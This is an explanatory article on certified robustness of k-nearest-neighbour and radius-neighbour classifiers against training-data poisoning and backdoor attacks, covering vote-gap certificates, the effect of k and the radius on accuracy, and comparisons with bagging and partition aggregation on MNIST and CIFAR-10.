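# Clean accuracy and certified robustness in nearest-neighbour classifiers: the effect of the neighbourhood size k and the radius r

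## How nearest-neighbour voting yields a guarantee against poisoned training data

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by taking a vote among the labels of the most similar training examples. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges introduced the method in 1951, and it remains one of the simplest in machine learning. The classifier stores the training set unchanged and does nearly all its work when an input arrives. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) lists video recommendation, document sorting and anomaly detection among the method's uses. Many of these systems gather their training data from online repositories or by crowdsourcing, so an outsider can add examples that then vote on the labels of new inputs.

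Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that if the winning label leads the nearest-neighbour vote by enough, an attacker cannot change the outcome by corrupting fewer than a calculable number of training examples. A larger neighbourhood allows a larger lead, but it also includes examples that resemble the input less and may belong to other classes, so past some point the classifier makes more mistakes even without an attack.

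### The two classifiers

kNN takes its vote among the k training examples closest to the input. rNN takes it among all training examples within distance r of the input. In both, each voter casts one vote for its own label, and the label with the most votes becomes the prediction.

Suppose a mail filter stores old messages labelled spam or legitimate. The five stored messages nearest to a new one lie at distances 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, and their labels are, in that order, spam, legitimate, spam, legitimate and legitimate. With k = 3, the filter classifies the new message as spam by two votes to one. With k = 5, it classifies it as legitimate by three to two. An rNN filter with r = 3 counts the same votes as k = 3, and one with r = 6 counts all five. The two classifiers can differ when the density of the data varies, because kNN always uses k neighbours, however distant, while rNN may have thousands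 around one input and none around another.

The choice of distance measure can change which training examples are nearest, and so which ones vote. Software first turns each message or image into a list of numbers, its features. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two such lists, and ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences, feature by feature. From (0, 0), the point (3, 3) is at a Euclidean distance of about 4.2 and an ℓ1 distance of 6, while (5, 0) is at distance 5 on both measures. The nearest neighbour is therefore (3, 3) under Euclidean distance and (5, 0) under ℓ1. Jia and colleagues used ℓ1 in their experiments, and Li and colleagues used Euclidean distance. The proof works with any measure, provided that the attacker's examples cannot alter it, as they could if the filter rescaled its features by averages over the training set.

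### Poisoning and backdoor attacks

Poisoning means corrupting a classifier by inserting, removing or modifying training examples. A single insertion can change the result of the mail filter with k = 3. Suppose the attacker adds a message labelled legitimate to the store, at distance 0.5 from the message being classified. The three nearest messages are now at distances 0.5, 1 and 2. The spam message at distance 3 no longer counts, so legitimate wins by two votes to one. Li and colleagues open their paper with the same situation, in which a single planted example overturns a three-neighbour vote.

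*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes availability attacks, which degrade a model on all inputs, from targeted attacks, which change its predictions on a few chosen inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training examples and gives them a label of the attacker's choosing, so that the model later assigns that label to any input with the trigger. In BadNets (2017), the first such attack, the trigger was a small patch added to some training images, and the classifier then put every image with the patch into the attacker's target class. An attacker can do the same to a nearest-neighbour mail filter by planting messages that contain an odd phrase and are labelled legitimate. Later spam with the same phrase is then close to the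 planted messages, whose votes count towards classifying it as legitimate.

Vassilev and colleagues report that even an adversary with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

### Why surviving known attacks is weak evidence

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) warn that a defence tested only against basic attacks may give "a false sense of security". They studied five filters that remove suspicious training points before a linear classifier learns from the rest. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, so they designed three new ones to evade them. With 3% poisoned data added, these attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on a dataset of film reviews. One of the filters removed any point that lay far from its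 fifth-nearest neighbour. Poisoned points in a tight cluster passed it easily because they were one another's neighbours.

The certificate for an input is the largest poisoning size for which the predicted label is proved not to change. Poisoning size is the number of training examples that the attacker inserts, removes or modifies. The proof covers every attack of that size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

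It does so only within a threat model, which is the defender's assumption about the changes an attacker can make to the training set. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, for example, define robustness against an attacker who can alter training examples, their labels and the test input within set limits, but who can neither insert nor delete training examples. A proof for that attacker says nothing about one who can add new examples. Jia and colleagues limit only the number of examples the attacker touches, and put no limit on what happens to each. (Rose and Oprea describe their result as a guarantee against label flipping, in which the attacker changes labels and nothing else. The theorem is broader than that: it covers insertion, removal and arbitrary modification.)

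Li and colleagues describe what an exhaustive check would require when the poisoned examples are already in the training set. The defender would have to delete every possible group of suspect examples in turn, rerun the classifier each time and see whether the label changes. With 60,000 training examples, there are about 1.8 billion ways to delete one or two of them. Searching through insertions is even harder, because an inserted example can have any features. The vote-gap argument requires only one count of the votes, so the defender can avoid the search.

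### Counting the attacker's changes

To state the guarantee exactly, Jia and colleagues define the poisoning size e from the clean training set D and the poisoned training set D*:

e = max(|D*|, |D|) − |D* ∩ D|

Here |D| is the number of examples in D, and D* ∩ D is the overlap, the set of examples that D and D* share. Suppose D has 100 training examples. If the attacker inserts 3, the larger set has 103 examples and the overlap has 100, so e = 3. If the attacker removes 3, the larger set has 100 and the overlap has 97, so e = 3 again. If the attacker modifies 3, both sets have 100 and the overlap has 97, so e is still 3. If the attacker removes 3 and inserts 2, the sets have 100 and 99 examples and the overlap has 97. Then e is 3 rather than 5, because the formula counts an insertion paired with a removal as one modification.

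### From a lead in votes to a certificate

Let a be the winning label and b the runner-up, with s_a and s_b votes. The guarantee depends on how far an attack of size e can shrink the vote gap, s_a − s_b.

Such an attack changes at most e of the voters. This follows directly for rNN, because whether an example lies within distance r of the input does not depend on the other examples. The attack therefore removes at most e voters and adds at most e.

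kNN needs more care, because deleting a voter pulls in the next example in line, and inserting a close one pushes out the farthest voter. Suppose first that, after the attack, some clean example has moved into the neighbourhood from outside. Every old voter that is still in the training set ranks ahead of that example and must still be voting. The only voters lost are then the ones that the attacker removed or modified, and there are at most e of those. Now suppose that no clean example has moved in. All the newcomers are the attacker's own, at most e again, and since the number of voters stays fixed at k, at most e old voters can have left.

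Every changed voter can do double damage, by taking one vote from a and giving one to b. The gap after the attack is therefore at least s_a − s_b − 2e. If that number is above zero, a still wins. If it is exactly zero, a wins only when the rule for breaking ties prefers a to b. Let t be 1 when the tie rule favours the winner and 0 when it does not. Both cases then reduce to one condition, that 2e be smaller than s_a − s_b + t, and the largest whole number that meets it is

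certificate = ⌈(s_a − s_b + t) / 2⌉ − 1

where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to a whole number.

If the vote is 8 to 3, one modification can change it to 7 to 4, a second to 6 to 5, and a third to 5 to 6, which flips the label. The label is therefore safe against two modifications, which matches the formula, since the gap is 5 and ⌈5/2⌉ − 1 = 2. With t = 1 the result is ⌈6/2⌉ − 1, which is also 2, because an odd gap that shrinks by two at a time never reaches a tie.

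When the gap between the two vote counts is even, modifications can produce a tie. For example, two modifications can turn a 7 to 3 vote into 5 to 5. If the tie rule favours the original winner, the label survives and the certificate is ⌈5/2⌉ − 1 = 2. Otherwise, the second modification changes the label and the certificate is ⌈4/2⌉ − 1 = 1.

With more than two classes, checking the runner-up b is still enough. Any other label starts with no more votes than b and can gain at most e, and a label that trails b by even one vote does no better than b, whatever the tie rule. If labels tie for second place, b must be the one that the tie rule ranks highest. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) handles this case explicitly in a theorem about ensembles of trained models that vote. Its formula adds one vote to each rival that the tie rule ranks above the winner,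 compares the winner with every rival, then halves the difference and rounds down. For the same votes and tie rule, this gives the same number as the formula above.

Ties in distance aside, the certificate is exact against an attacker with full freedom, because relabelling one more of a's voters as b than the certificate allows always changes the prediction. The certificate can be pessimistic against a weaker attacker, such as one who can only insert examples. In rNN, an insertion gives b a vote but removes no other vote, so the gap falls by one per example instead of two. With r = 3, the planted message at distance 0.5 would have changed the filter's vote from 2–1 to a 2–2 tie, whereas with k = 3 it produced an outright loss. An rNN classifier with a gap of 5 withstands four insertions, although its certificate is 2. In general, kNN doesn't have this extra margin, because an insertion can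 displace one of a's voters.

The proof so far starts from clean data. Defenders rarely know that their data are clean, but the proof still applies because swapping D and D* in the definition of poisoning size leaves e unchanged. The defender can therefore count votes in the training set it has, poisoned or not. If the defender is confident that at most e of those examples are corrupt, in the sense of the definition, then a certificate of e or more proves that the clean data would have produced the same label. Li and colleagues frame their problem the same way. Their trainer collects data from doubtful sources, trusts some upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and wants to know whether a given prediction is still usable. The argument assumes that k was fixed beforehand, not chosen using the same data.

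### Ties

The phrase "ranks ahead" in the argument for kNN assumes a fixed order even among training examples that are equally far from the input. When there is room for only some of these examples, kNN usually picks among them at random. Two runs on the same clean data may then use different neighbours, so a changed vote no longer points to an attack. Leaving the choice to the software is not much better. *Nearest Neighbors*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that if neighbours k and k + 1 are equally distant but have different labels, the result depends on the order of the training data.

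Jia and colleagues fix the tie-breaking order in advance. One way is to run each training example, features and label together, through a cryptographic hash function, which produces a number that is almost certainly unique, and to prefer the example with the higher number. The attacker then cannot affect the order of any two clean examples, as the proof requires. An attacker could still craft poisoned examples with high hash values and win every tie in distance, but this would not weaken the certificate, because the proof already assumes that all the attacker's examples are among the voters. In their own experiments, Jia and colleagues used a simpler order based on each example's position in the dataset.

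Tied votes also need a fixed rule, and the paper's rule is that the higher-numbered label wins. If labels 2 and 3 tie for first place, the prediction is 3. If a coin toss decided ties instead, a tied vote on clean data would have no definite prediction to protect, and a winner with an even gap would always get the lower certificate, the one with t = 0. Rose and Oprea also include a fixed tie-breaking rule in their definition of a classifier.

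### From certificates to certified accuracy

A certificate concerns one input. To judge a classifier as a whole, Jia and colleagues use certified accuracy, CA(e), which is the lowest accuracy on a test set that any attack of poisoning size at most e can cause:

CA(e) = the minimum, over all poisoned sets D* of poisoning size at most e, of the share of test inputs that the classifier trained on D* labels correctly

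At e = 0 the only permitted training set is the clean one, so CA(0) is clean accuracy, the accuracy with no attack. For a backdoor attack the formula is the same, but the test inputs already contain the trigger, so the votes counted are those around the triggered input.

For larger e nobody can compute the minimum by going through all the poisoned sets. The certificates give a lower bound on it. A test input counts towards the bound at e if the classifier labels it correctly on the clean data and its certificate is at least e. Here are five made-up test inputs for a kNN classifier with k = 11 and two classes:

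| Test input | Votes | Label correct? | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 to 0 | yes | 5 |
| B | 8 to 3 | yes | 2 |
| C | 7 to 4 | yes | 1 |
| D | 6 to 5 | yes | 0 |
| E | 9 to 2 | no | 3 |

Clean accuracy is four out of five, or 80%. One poisoned example might flip D, so the bound on CA(1) is 60%. The bound falls to 40% at e = 2, when C is no longer certified, and is 20% from e = 3 to e = 5, when only A is still certified. It is zero from e = 6 on.

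Input E never counts, although its certificate is larger than those of B, C and D. Nine of its eleven neighbours have the wrong label, and the proof shows only that three poisoned examples cannot change the result. A stable wrong prediction is as easy to certify as a stable correct one, because robustness does not depend on the true label. For the same reason, as Li and colleagues point out, a defender can check robustness for a new input whose true label is unknown.

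The figures are lower bounds because the calculation treats each input as if the attacker could use all the allowed changes on it alone. Flipping B takes three changes near B, and flipping C takes two near C. At e = 3 the calculation counts both as flipped, though three changes may not be enough to flip the two together. Jia and colleagues get tighter bounds for rNN by certifying groups of inputs jointly.

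### The ceiling that k sets

Only k examples vote in kNN, so the gap cannot exceed k, and it reaches k only when all the voters agree. When ties do not favour the winner, the certificate is therefore at most ⌈k/2⌉ − 1 for any data. This limit is 2 for k = 5, 5 for k = 11 and 50 for k = 101. When ties do favour the winner, the limit rises by one for even k and stays the same for odd k. In a unanimous vote, all the other labels tie at zero, so the tie-breaking rule favours the winner only if the winner is the highest-numbered label.

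Features that separate the classes more cleanly can bring a vote closer to unanimity, but only a larger k can raise this limit. At k = 1 the limit is zero under either tie rule, because a single planted example closer to the input than any other decides the label.

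## A worked example: why a larger neighbourhood gains tolerance and loses accuracy

A larger k raises the limit on the certificate, but an input benefits only if the additional neighbours have the right label. In a simplified, made-up example, a test input sits in the middle of a cluster of m training examples, all of its own class. All other training examples belong to a second class. k is odd, so the two classes cannot tie.

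### One input in one cluster

When k is at most m, all k neighbours come from the cluster and vote for the right class, so the vote gap is k. When k is larger than m, each neighbour beyond the first m votes for the wrong class. This gives m right votes and k − m wrong ones, so the gap is 2m − k. Once k exceeds 2m, the wrong votes outnumber the right ones and the classifier mislabels the input even without an attack.

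For a cluster of 200 examples the numbers are as follows. (For an odd gap g, the certificate is (g − 1)/2.)

| k | Votes, right to wrong | Gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 11 to 0 | 11 | 5 |
| 101 | 101 to 0 | 101 | 50 |
| 201 | 200 to 1 | 199 | 99 |
| 301 | 200 to 101 | 99 | 49 |
| 401 | 200 to 201 | – | misclassified |

The certificate rises by one for every two neighbours added until k reaches the size of the cluster, then falls at the same rate. It is 50 at both k = 101 and k = 299. At k = 399 the vote is 200 to 199 and the certificate is zero.

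For this input, the predicted label is correct from k = 1 to k = 399, but as the neighbourhood grows too large, tolerance falls long before the label becomes wrong. At k = 399, one modified training example could flip the label, and a defender who looked only at clean accuracy would miss this.

### The smallest k that can certify e

Surviving a poisoning size of e takes a gap of at least 2e + 1, and the gap here is the smaller of k and 2m − k. Both must be large enough, which gives two conditions:

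k ≥ 2e + 1

m ≥ (k + 2e + 1) / 2

The first condition restates the limit that k places on certificates for any data. A certificate of e = 10 requires at least 21 neighbours. The second condition sets the minimum cluster size for an input, which grows with k. At e = 10, the minimum is 21 points when k = 21, 61 when k = 101, and 211 when k = 401.

In this model, k = 2e + 1 is the best choice for a given e, because a smaller k certifies no inputs at that poisoning size and a larger k certifies the same inputs or fewer.

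### Clusters of several sizes

One input cannot show the effect on accuracy, since its label is simply right or wrong. Suppose instead that the test set has equal shares of inputs from clusters of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples, each surrounded by the other class as before. The two conditions then give these values of certified accuracy:

| k | CA(0) | CA(10) | CA(50) | CA(200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
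| 9 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 101 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 401 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The first column is exact, and the others are lower bounds. With k = 21, the classifier mislabels inputs from the clusters of 10, because they get ten correct votes and eleven wrong ones. With k = 101, it also mislabels inputs from the clusters of 30. Inputs from the clusters of 100 still get the correct label at k = 101, but the vote is 100 to 1, which gives a certificate of 49, one short of what the column for e = 50 requires.

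The four rows cross when plotted against e. The curve for k = 9 stays at 100% up to e = 4 and then drops to zero. Of the four, k = 21 is best from e = 5 to e = 10, k = 101 from 11 to 49, and k = 401 from 51 to 200, while k = 101 and k = 401 tie at e = 50. It therefore makes little sense to call one k more robust than another without specifying a poisoning size.

All of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the small clusters. If every cluster had 1,000 examples, k = 401 would label every input correctly and certify all of them at e = 200. In a real dataset, the small clusters would be rare classes or unusual examples of common ones, and these inputs are the first to be misclassified as k grows.

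### Attackers who can only insert, or only remove

All these certificates assume an attacker who can insert, remove and modify at will. In this model, the best k can be different if the attacker is weaker.

An attacker who can add training examples but cannot change or remove existing ones does the most damage by placing e examples exactly at the test input, all labelled with the same rival class. These become the nearest neighbours and push out the e farthest voters, so only the k − e nearest clean examples still vote. The label is safe from every attack with e insertions exactly when the original winner leads every rival by more than e votes among those k − e examples.

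The attacker never does better by inserting fewer points or placing them farther from the test point. Each inserted point that becomes a neighbour adds one vote for the rival class and displaces one clean neighbour. If the displaced neighbour already had the rival label, the vote gap stays the same; otherwise, it shrinks.

Suppose m = 20 and k = 30, and ties go against the winner. The clean vote is 20 to 10, so the general formula gives a certificate of 4. But the first ten insertions only replace ten wrong votes with ten other wrong votes, so the vote stays 20 to 10. After fourteen insertions it is 16 to 14, and the fifteenth makes it 15 to 15 and changes the label. The input therefore tolerates 14 insertions, more than three times the certificate.

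The same count works for an attacker who can only remove examples. The best attack deletes e members of the cluster, and examples from outside move in to fill any empty places. For odd k below 2m, the input tolerates (k − 1)/2 insertions or m − (k + 1)/2 removals. With m = 200:

| k | Any change | Insertions only | Removals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 199 |
| 11 | 5 | 5 | 194 |
| 101 | 50 | 50 | 149 |
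| 201 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| 301 | 49 | 150 | 49 |

The general certificate is always the smaller of the certificates for insertions alone and removals alone. As k grows, it rises with the tolerance to insertions until the tolerance to removals becomes the smaller of the two, and then it falls. The tolerance to insertions alone keeps growing until the predicted label becomes wrong. At k = 399, where the vote is 200 to 199, the input would still tolerate 199 insertions.

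Real data partly support this pattern. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, define separate attackers who replace, relabel, add or remove training examples, each knowing which test input is the target. They tested kNN on MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The number of replacements or additions needed to flip a label grew almost in proportion to k, while removal took far more changes than either. Clean accuracy fell only slightly as k grew, and with a large k about 80% of test digits kept their correct label against 100 replacements. The cluster model gives near-proportional growth while k is smaller than m, so most of these digits probably sat in large, fairly pure neighbourhoods.

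The insertion test starts from clean data. A defender who already holds data with up to e planted examples needs the removal test, which checks whether taking them out could change the label. The two tests differ because a rule that allows only insertions does not treat the clean and poisoned sets alike, as the general definition of poisoning size does. Suppose k = 11 and the defender's data contain a cluster of 200 examples around an input, all with the same label. Even if 194 of them were planted, the six genuine ones would still win the vote 6 to 5, so the clean data would have produced the same label. For this defender a small k certifies more than a large one, but it does not protect accuracy. Six examples planted right at the input would still flip an eleven-neighbour vote. The defender would then see a 6 to 5 vote for the wrong label, which the removal test would not certify.

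In rNN, a removal, like an insertion, shrinks the gap by only one, so a gap of 21 withstands any mix of 20 insertions and removals. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) prove a matching result in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* for models that predict a number as the median of a set of votes. For example, if four of five votes are below a threshold, the median stays below it after any one replacement, or after any two insertions or removals.

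### Mixed labels

Real neighbourhoods are seldom pure. Suppose a share p of the neighbours carry the right label and the rest carry one other label. Among k voters the gap is then about pk − (1 − p)k, or (2p − 1)k. For that to reach 2e + 1, k must be about

(2e + 1) / (2p − 1)

For e = 10, the smallest odd k is 21 when p = 1, 27 when p = 0.9, 43 when p = 0.75, 105 when p = 0.6 and 211 when p = 0.55. The required k grows without limit as p approaches one half.

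The cluster has to be large enough to supply that many voters, and impurity reduces both the peak gap and the k at which the label turns wrong. In a cluster of 200 with p = 0.75, the gap peaks at about 100, compared with 200 in a pure cluster, and the label turns wrong at about k = 300 instead of 400.

The formula also describes an average, and individual inputs vary. With p = 0.6 and k = 105, the expected vote is 63 to 42, which gives the gap of 21 that e = 10 requires. But the number of right votes has a standard deviation of about five, and the gap has a standard deviation of about ten, so only around half of such inputs would reach 21. k has to be about 265 for the expected gap to exceed 21 by two standard deviations. In noisy regions, the k given by the formula is therefore better treated as a minimum than as a recommendation.

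Since p differs between inputs, no single k suits them all. Balsubramani, Dasgupta and colleagues (2019), in *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification*, choose k separately for each input and use larger values where labels are noisy. They report accuracy comparable to kNN with the best single k, and sometimes better. They designed the rule for clean accuracy. The certificate formula assumes a fixed k, so it does not apply to a rule that chooses k from the neighbours' labels, which an attacker may have planted.

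### How clean accuracy depends on k

In the pure clusters, k = 1 was as accurate as any classifier could be. It no longer is when labels are mixed, because it copies a single neighbour's label, which is wrong a quarter of the time when p = 0.75. With 11 neighbours from the same mixture, the majority is wrong 3.4% of the time, and with 21 it is wrong 0.6% of the time. Error from this chance variation is called variance, and error from neighbours too far away to resemble the input is called bias. The error is mainly variance when k is small and mainly bias when k is large.

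*Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2014) quantifies two opposing effects of k for two classes labelled 0 and 1. With n training examples, the k nearest neighbours of an input come from a region around it that holds about k/n of the data. The classifier averages their labels, and this average has a standard deviation of about 1/√k. Errors therefore concentrate on inputs whose surrounding region does not favour the right class by at least about 1/√k. The paper calls these inputs the effective boundary and proves that, with high probability, kNN disagrees with the best possible classifier on little more than the share of inputs in it. Increasing k shrinks the boundary by reducing 1/√k, but also widens it by increasing k/n.

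One of their examples is close to the cluster model. Two classes occupy separate intervals on a line, and kNN is likely to err only where the region around the input that holds a share k/n of the data includes a substantial part of the wrong class. This depends on the number of training examples between the input and the other class, whatever the distance. The same is true of the cluster model, whose formulas use the count m and no distances.

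Hall, Park and Samworth (2008), in *Choice of neighbor order in nearest-neighbor classification*, give a formula for the error itself. For two classes with smooth, overlapping distributions, the error of kNN exceeds the lowest achievable error by approximately

C₁/k + C₂(k/ν)^(4/d)

Here d is the number of features, ν is the expected number of training examples in one class (the number in the other class grows in proportion), and C₁ and C₂ depend on the two distributions. The first term is the variance and the second is the bias. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best k proportional to ν^(4/(d+4)).

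The best k can be surprisingly large. In one simulation, with a single feature and about 100 training examples from each of two heavily overlapping classes, the lowest error came at k = 103, about half the training set. The error was 31.2%, and the lowest possible for any classifier was 30.7%. The best k grows more slowly than the training set, particularly when there are many features. With two features, four times as much data raised the best k from 27 to 71. With sixteen features, a hundred times as much data raised it only from 25 to 61. Both increases were close to what the formula predicts.

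With unlimited data, both kinds of error can vanish. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that, under mild conditions, the error of the single nearest neighbour approaches at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest error that any classifier can achieve. If R is 25%, that limit is 37.5%. They also showed that the error falls to R if k grows without bound while k/n shrinks to zero, a property called consistency. Charles Stone's work of 1977 began a series of results that removed all assumptions about the distribution for data in ordinary Euclidean space. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, who trace this history, extended the result to a wider range of spaces. A fixed k is not enough for consistency, however large. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction to the field, compares 1 neighbour with 100 on noisy labels and finds that 100 makes far fewer mistakes but is still not consistent.

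Consistency and certification require conflicting conditions on k. To withstand corruption of a fixed share c of the training set, a defender needs k ≥ 2cn + 1, which keeps k/n above 2c. For 1% of 60,000 examples, that means at least 1,201 neighbours. The consistency theorem no longer applies, because it requires k/n to go to zero. Such a large k does no harm when the classes form a few large, pure clusters, but consistency is no longer guaranteed for every distribution.

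Other learning methods face a similar limit. Gao and colleagues prove that learning can be both accurate and certified as long as the number of examples the attacker can change grows more slowly than the training set. If the attacker can change a fixed share of the training set, then on some classification problems any learner that would succeed on clean data gets almost every targeted input wrong.

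### Where the trade-off begins

Variance and bias together put the best k for clean accuracy somewhere above 1 in most real data. Below that value, a defender who raises k gains on both counts. The five cluster sizes used earlier show this once their labels are noisy. Let each example in a cluster carry the right label with probability 0.75, independently of the others, and the outside class's label otherwise. Everything beyond the cluster belongs to the outside class, as before. The expected results, for clean accuracy and for the lower bound on CA(2), are:

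| k | CA(0) | CA(2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0% |
| 5 | 90% | 24% |
| 11 | 96% | 68% |
| 21 | 79% | 76% |
| 101 | 60% | 60% |

Clean accuracy and the certified figure both rise from k = 1 to k = 11, so a defender with k = 5 can double the neighbourhood and improve both. Clean accuracy peaks at k = 11. At k = 21 it is 17 points lower, because the clusters of 10 can no longer form a majority, while the certified figure is 8 points higher. This is the only step where the defender has to choose between the two. By k = 101 both figures have fallen, and the additional neighbours would help only against a larger attack. At k = 21 no certificate can exceed 10, whereas at k = 101 the bound is still close to 60% at e = 10.

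## Tests of k on MNIST and CIFAR-10, compared with bagging and partition aggregation

Jia and colleagues tested kNN on two sets of real images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, to measure how k affects clean and certified accuracy. They then compared kNN and rNN with bagging and partition aggregation, two defences in which many trained models vote. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.

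### Three values of k

Before measuring ℓ1 distances, Jia and colleagues converted each image to HOG features (histograms of oriented gradients), which record the directions in which brightness changes within each small patch. These features improved certified accuracy. A fixed formula produces them, so poisoned training data cannot alter them. If the features had come from a pre-trained network, an attacker might have poisoned that network as well.

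The tests used k = 5,000 by default, as well as 1,000 and 3,000. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a smaller k gave higher clean accuracy, but certified accuracy fell faster as the poisoning size grew.

k limits the certificate size, which partly explains that faster fall. The largest possible certificate is 499 for k = 1,000, 1,499 for k = 3,000 and 2,499 for k = 5,000, or one higher in each case if the tie rule favours the winner. The MNIST plots run to a poisoning size of about 3,000, so the curve for k = 1,000 must reach zero about a sixth of the way along the axis.

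A larger k can raise the certificate even when a smaller share of the additional neighbours have the right label. Suppose 60% of the nearest 1,000 images have the right label and 20% have the runner-up label. The gap is 400 votes and the certificate is 199. If the shares among the nearest 5,000 are 35% and 20%, the gap is 750 votes and the certificate is 374. Because k is five times larger, the certificate falls only if the lead, as a share of the votes, shrinks to less than a fifth of its former size.

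All three values of k are large. Clean accuracy fell at each step from 1,000 to 5,000, so it probably peaks below 3,000. The experiment therefore covers the range in which raising k increases tolerance but lowers clean accuracy. It does not show how far k could be raised from a small value, such as 5, before clean accuracy began to fall.

### A neighbourhood as large as a class

Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so with k = 5,000 the neighbourhood is exactly the size of one class. A vote is unanimous only if every training image of the winning class lies closer to the input than any image of the other nine classes. The limit of 2,499, which is 5% of the training set, can therefore be reached only if the features separate the classes perfectly around the input.

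When k equals the class size, the share of neighbours with the right label is also the share of the class that lies inside the neighbourhood. If 30% of the neighbours of a cat photograph are cats, then 70% of the cats in the training set lie outside the neighbourhood.

On CIFAR-10, raising k above 5,000 cannot raise the limit, because each class has only 5,000 training images that can vote for it. The cluster in the worked example had the same problem. At k = 9,500, at least 4,500 votes go to the nine wrong classes. Even if those classes share the votes equally, each gets 500, so the largest possible gap is 4,500 and the largest possible certificate is 2,249. MNIST has 6,000 training images per digit on average, so k = 5,000 is slightly smaller than a typical class.

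kNN can work with neighbourhoods this large because, with ten classes, the right label doesn't need more than half the votes, as it did in the two-class cluster model. It can win with little more than a tenth if the wrong votes are spread evenly over the other labels. For example, a label with 1,000 of the 5,000 votes wins by 555 if the other nine labels share the remaining 4,000 as evenly as possible, and its certificate is 277.

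### The backdoor tests

The trigger in the backdoor tests was a white square in the bottom right corner of the image, 5×5 pixels on MNIST and 10×10 on CIFAR-10 (about 3% and 10% of the image). For both kNN and rNN, certified accuracy was similar to that in the ordinary poisoning tests. A larger k in kNN again lowered clean accuracy but increased tolerance to poisoning.

Jia and colleagues attribute the similarity to the fact that the square alone did not change the labels predicted by a classifier with clean training data. A larger trigger might change them by moving the image to a different neighbourhood, and accuracy would then fall even without poisoning. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) similarly assumes that voting defences in general protect against backdoors as long as the trigger does not succeed without poisoned training data.

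### Bagging

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains each model on a random subsample of ξ training examples and outputs the label that most of the models predict. The draws are independent and with replacement, so an example can appear in several subsamples. A poisoned example can affect only the models whose subsamples contain it.

Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) turned this into a certificate in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*. If an attacker modifies e of n training examples, a random subsample avoids all of them with probability (1 − e/n)^ξ. In the worst case, every model with a poisoned subsample switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. Apart from a negligible rounding term, the label is safe as long as the winner's lead, as a share of all the votes, exceeds

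2 × (1 − (1 − e/n)^ξ)

With 100 modified examples on MNIST, about 3% of subsamples of size 20 contain at least one of them, and the required lead is 6.6%. With subsamples of size 100, about 15% are affected and the required lead is 30.7%.

A small ξ therefore has much the same effect as a large k. It raises tolerance to poisoning, but each model is trained on fewer examples and makes more mistakes. In the paper's experiments, a larger ξ raised clean accuracy but made certified accuracy fall faster as the poisoning size grew. With ξ = 100 and 1,000 models, certified accuracy on MNIST was 91.1% at a poisoning size of 100.

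As with nearest neighbours, the tolerance depends on what the attacker can do. If the winning class leads by half the votes and ξ = 20, bagging on MNIST withstands 856 modifications, 1,228 insertions or 2,043 removals. Removals do the least damage because they shrink the pool of clean examples without adding poisoned ones.

Training a model on every possible subsample would take far too long, so bagging estimates the vote shares from a limited number of models. Its certificates therefore hold only with high probability. In these experiments, the probability that at least one test image received too large a certificate was at most 0.1%. The certificates for kNN and partition aggregation are deterministic.

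### Partition aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) replaces bagging's random subsamples with a fixed division of the training set. A hash function assigns each example to one of ζ partitions based on the example's content. The defender trains one model on each partition, and the models vote. Inserting or removing an example changes only one partition, and so at most one vote.

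A larger ζ means more voters and a higher limit on the certificate, but each model has less to learn from. Levine and Feizi used neural networks as the models, with these results:

| Dataset | Partitions | Average images per partition | Accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
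| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | – |

The median tolerance is the number of insertions and removals at which certified accuracy is 50%. The last row has no median tolerance because its clean accuracy is below 50%.

With 3,000 partitions on MNIST, voting raises accuracy from about 50% for a single model to 93%. Going from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions raises the median tolerance by 14% and lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

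On CIFAR-10, adding partitions lowers both clean accuracy and the median tolerance. The models become so weak that the vote gap, as a share of the votes, shrinks faster than the number of voters grows. In the cluster model, both measures also fall for kNN once k is too large.

The trade-off is much milder when the models start from good features. Levine and Feizi also built a version that defends against attackers who can change labels but not images. It learns features from all the training images without their labels, then trains each model using only the labels in its own partition. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of partitions from 50 to 1,000 lowered clean accuracy only from 90.89% to 89.02% and raised the median tolerance from 25 changed labels to 392.

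### Two voters for one modified example

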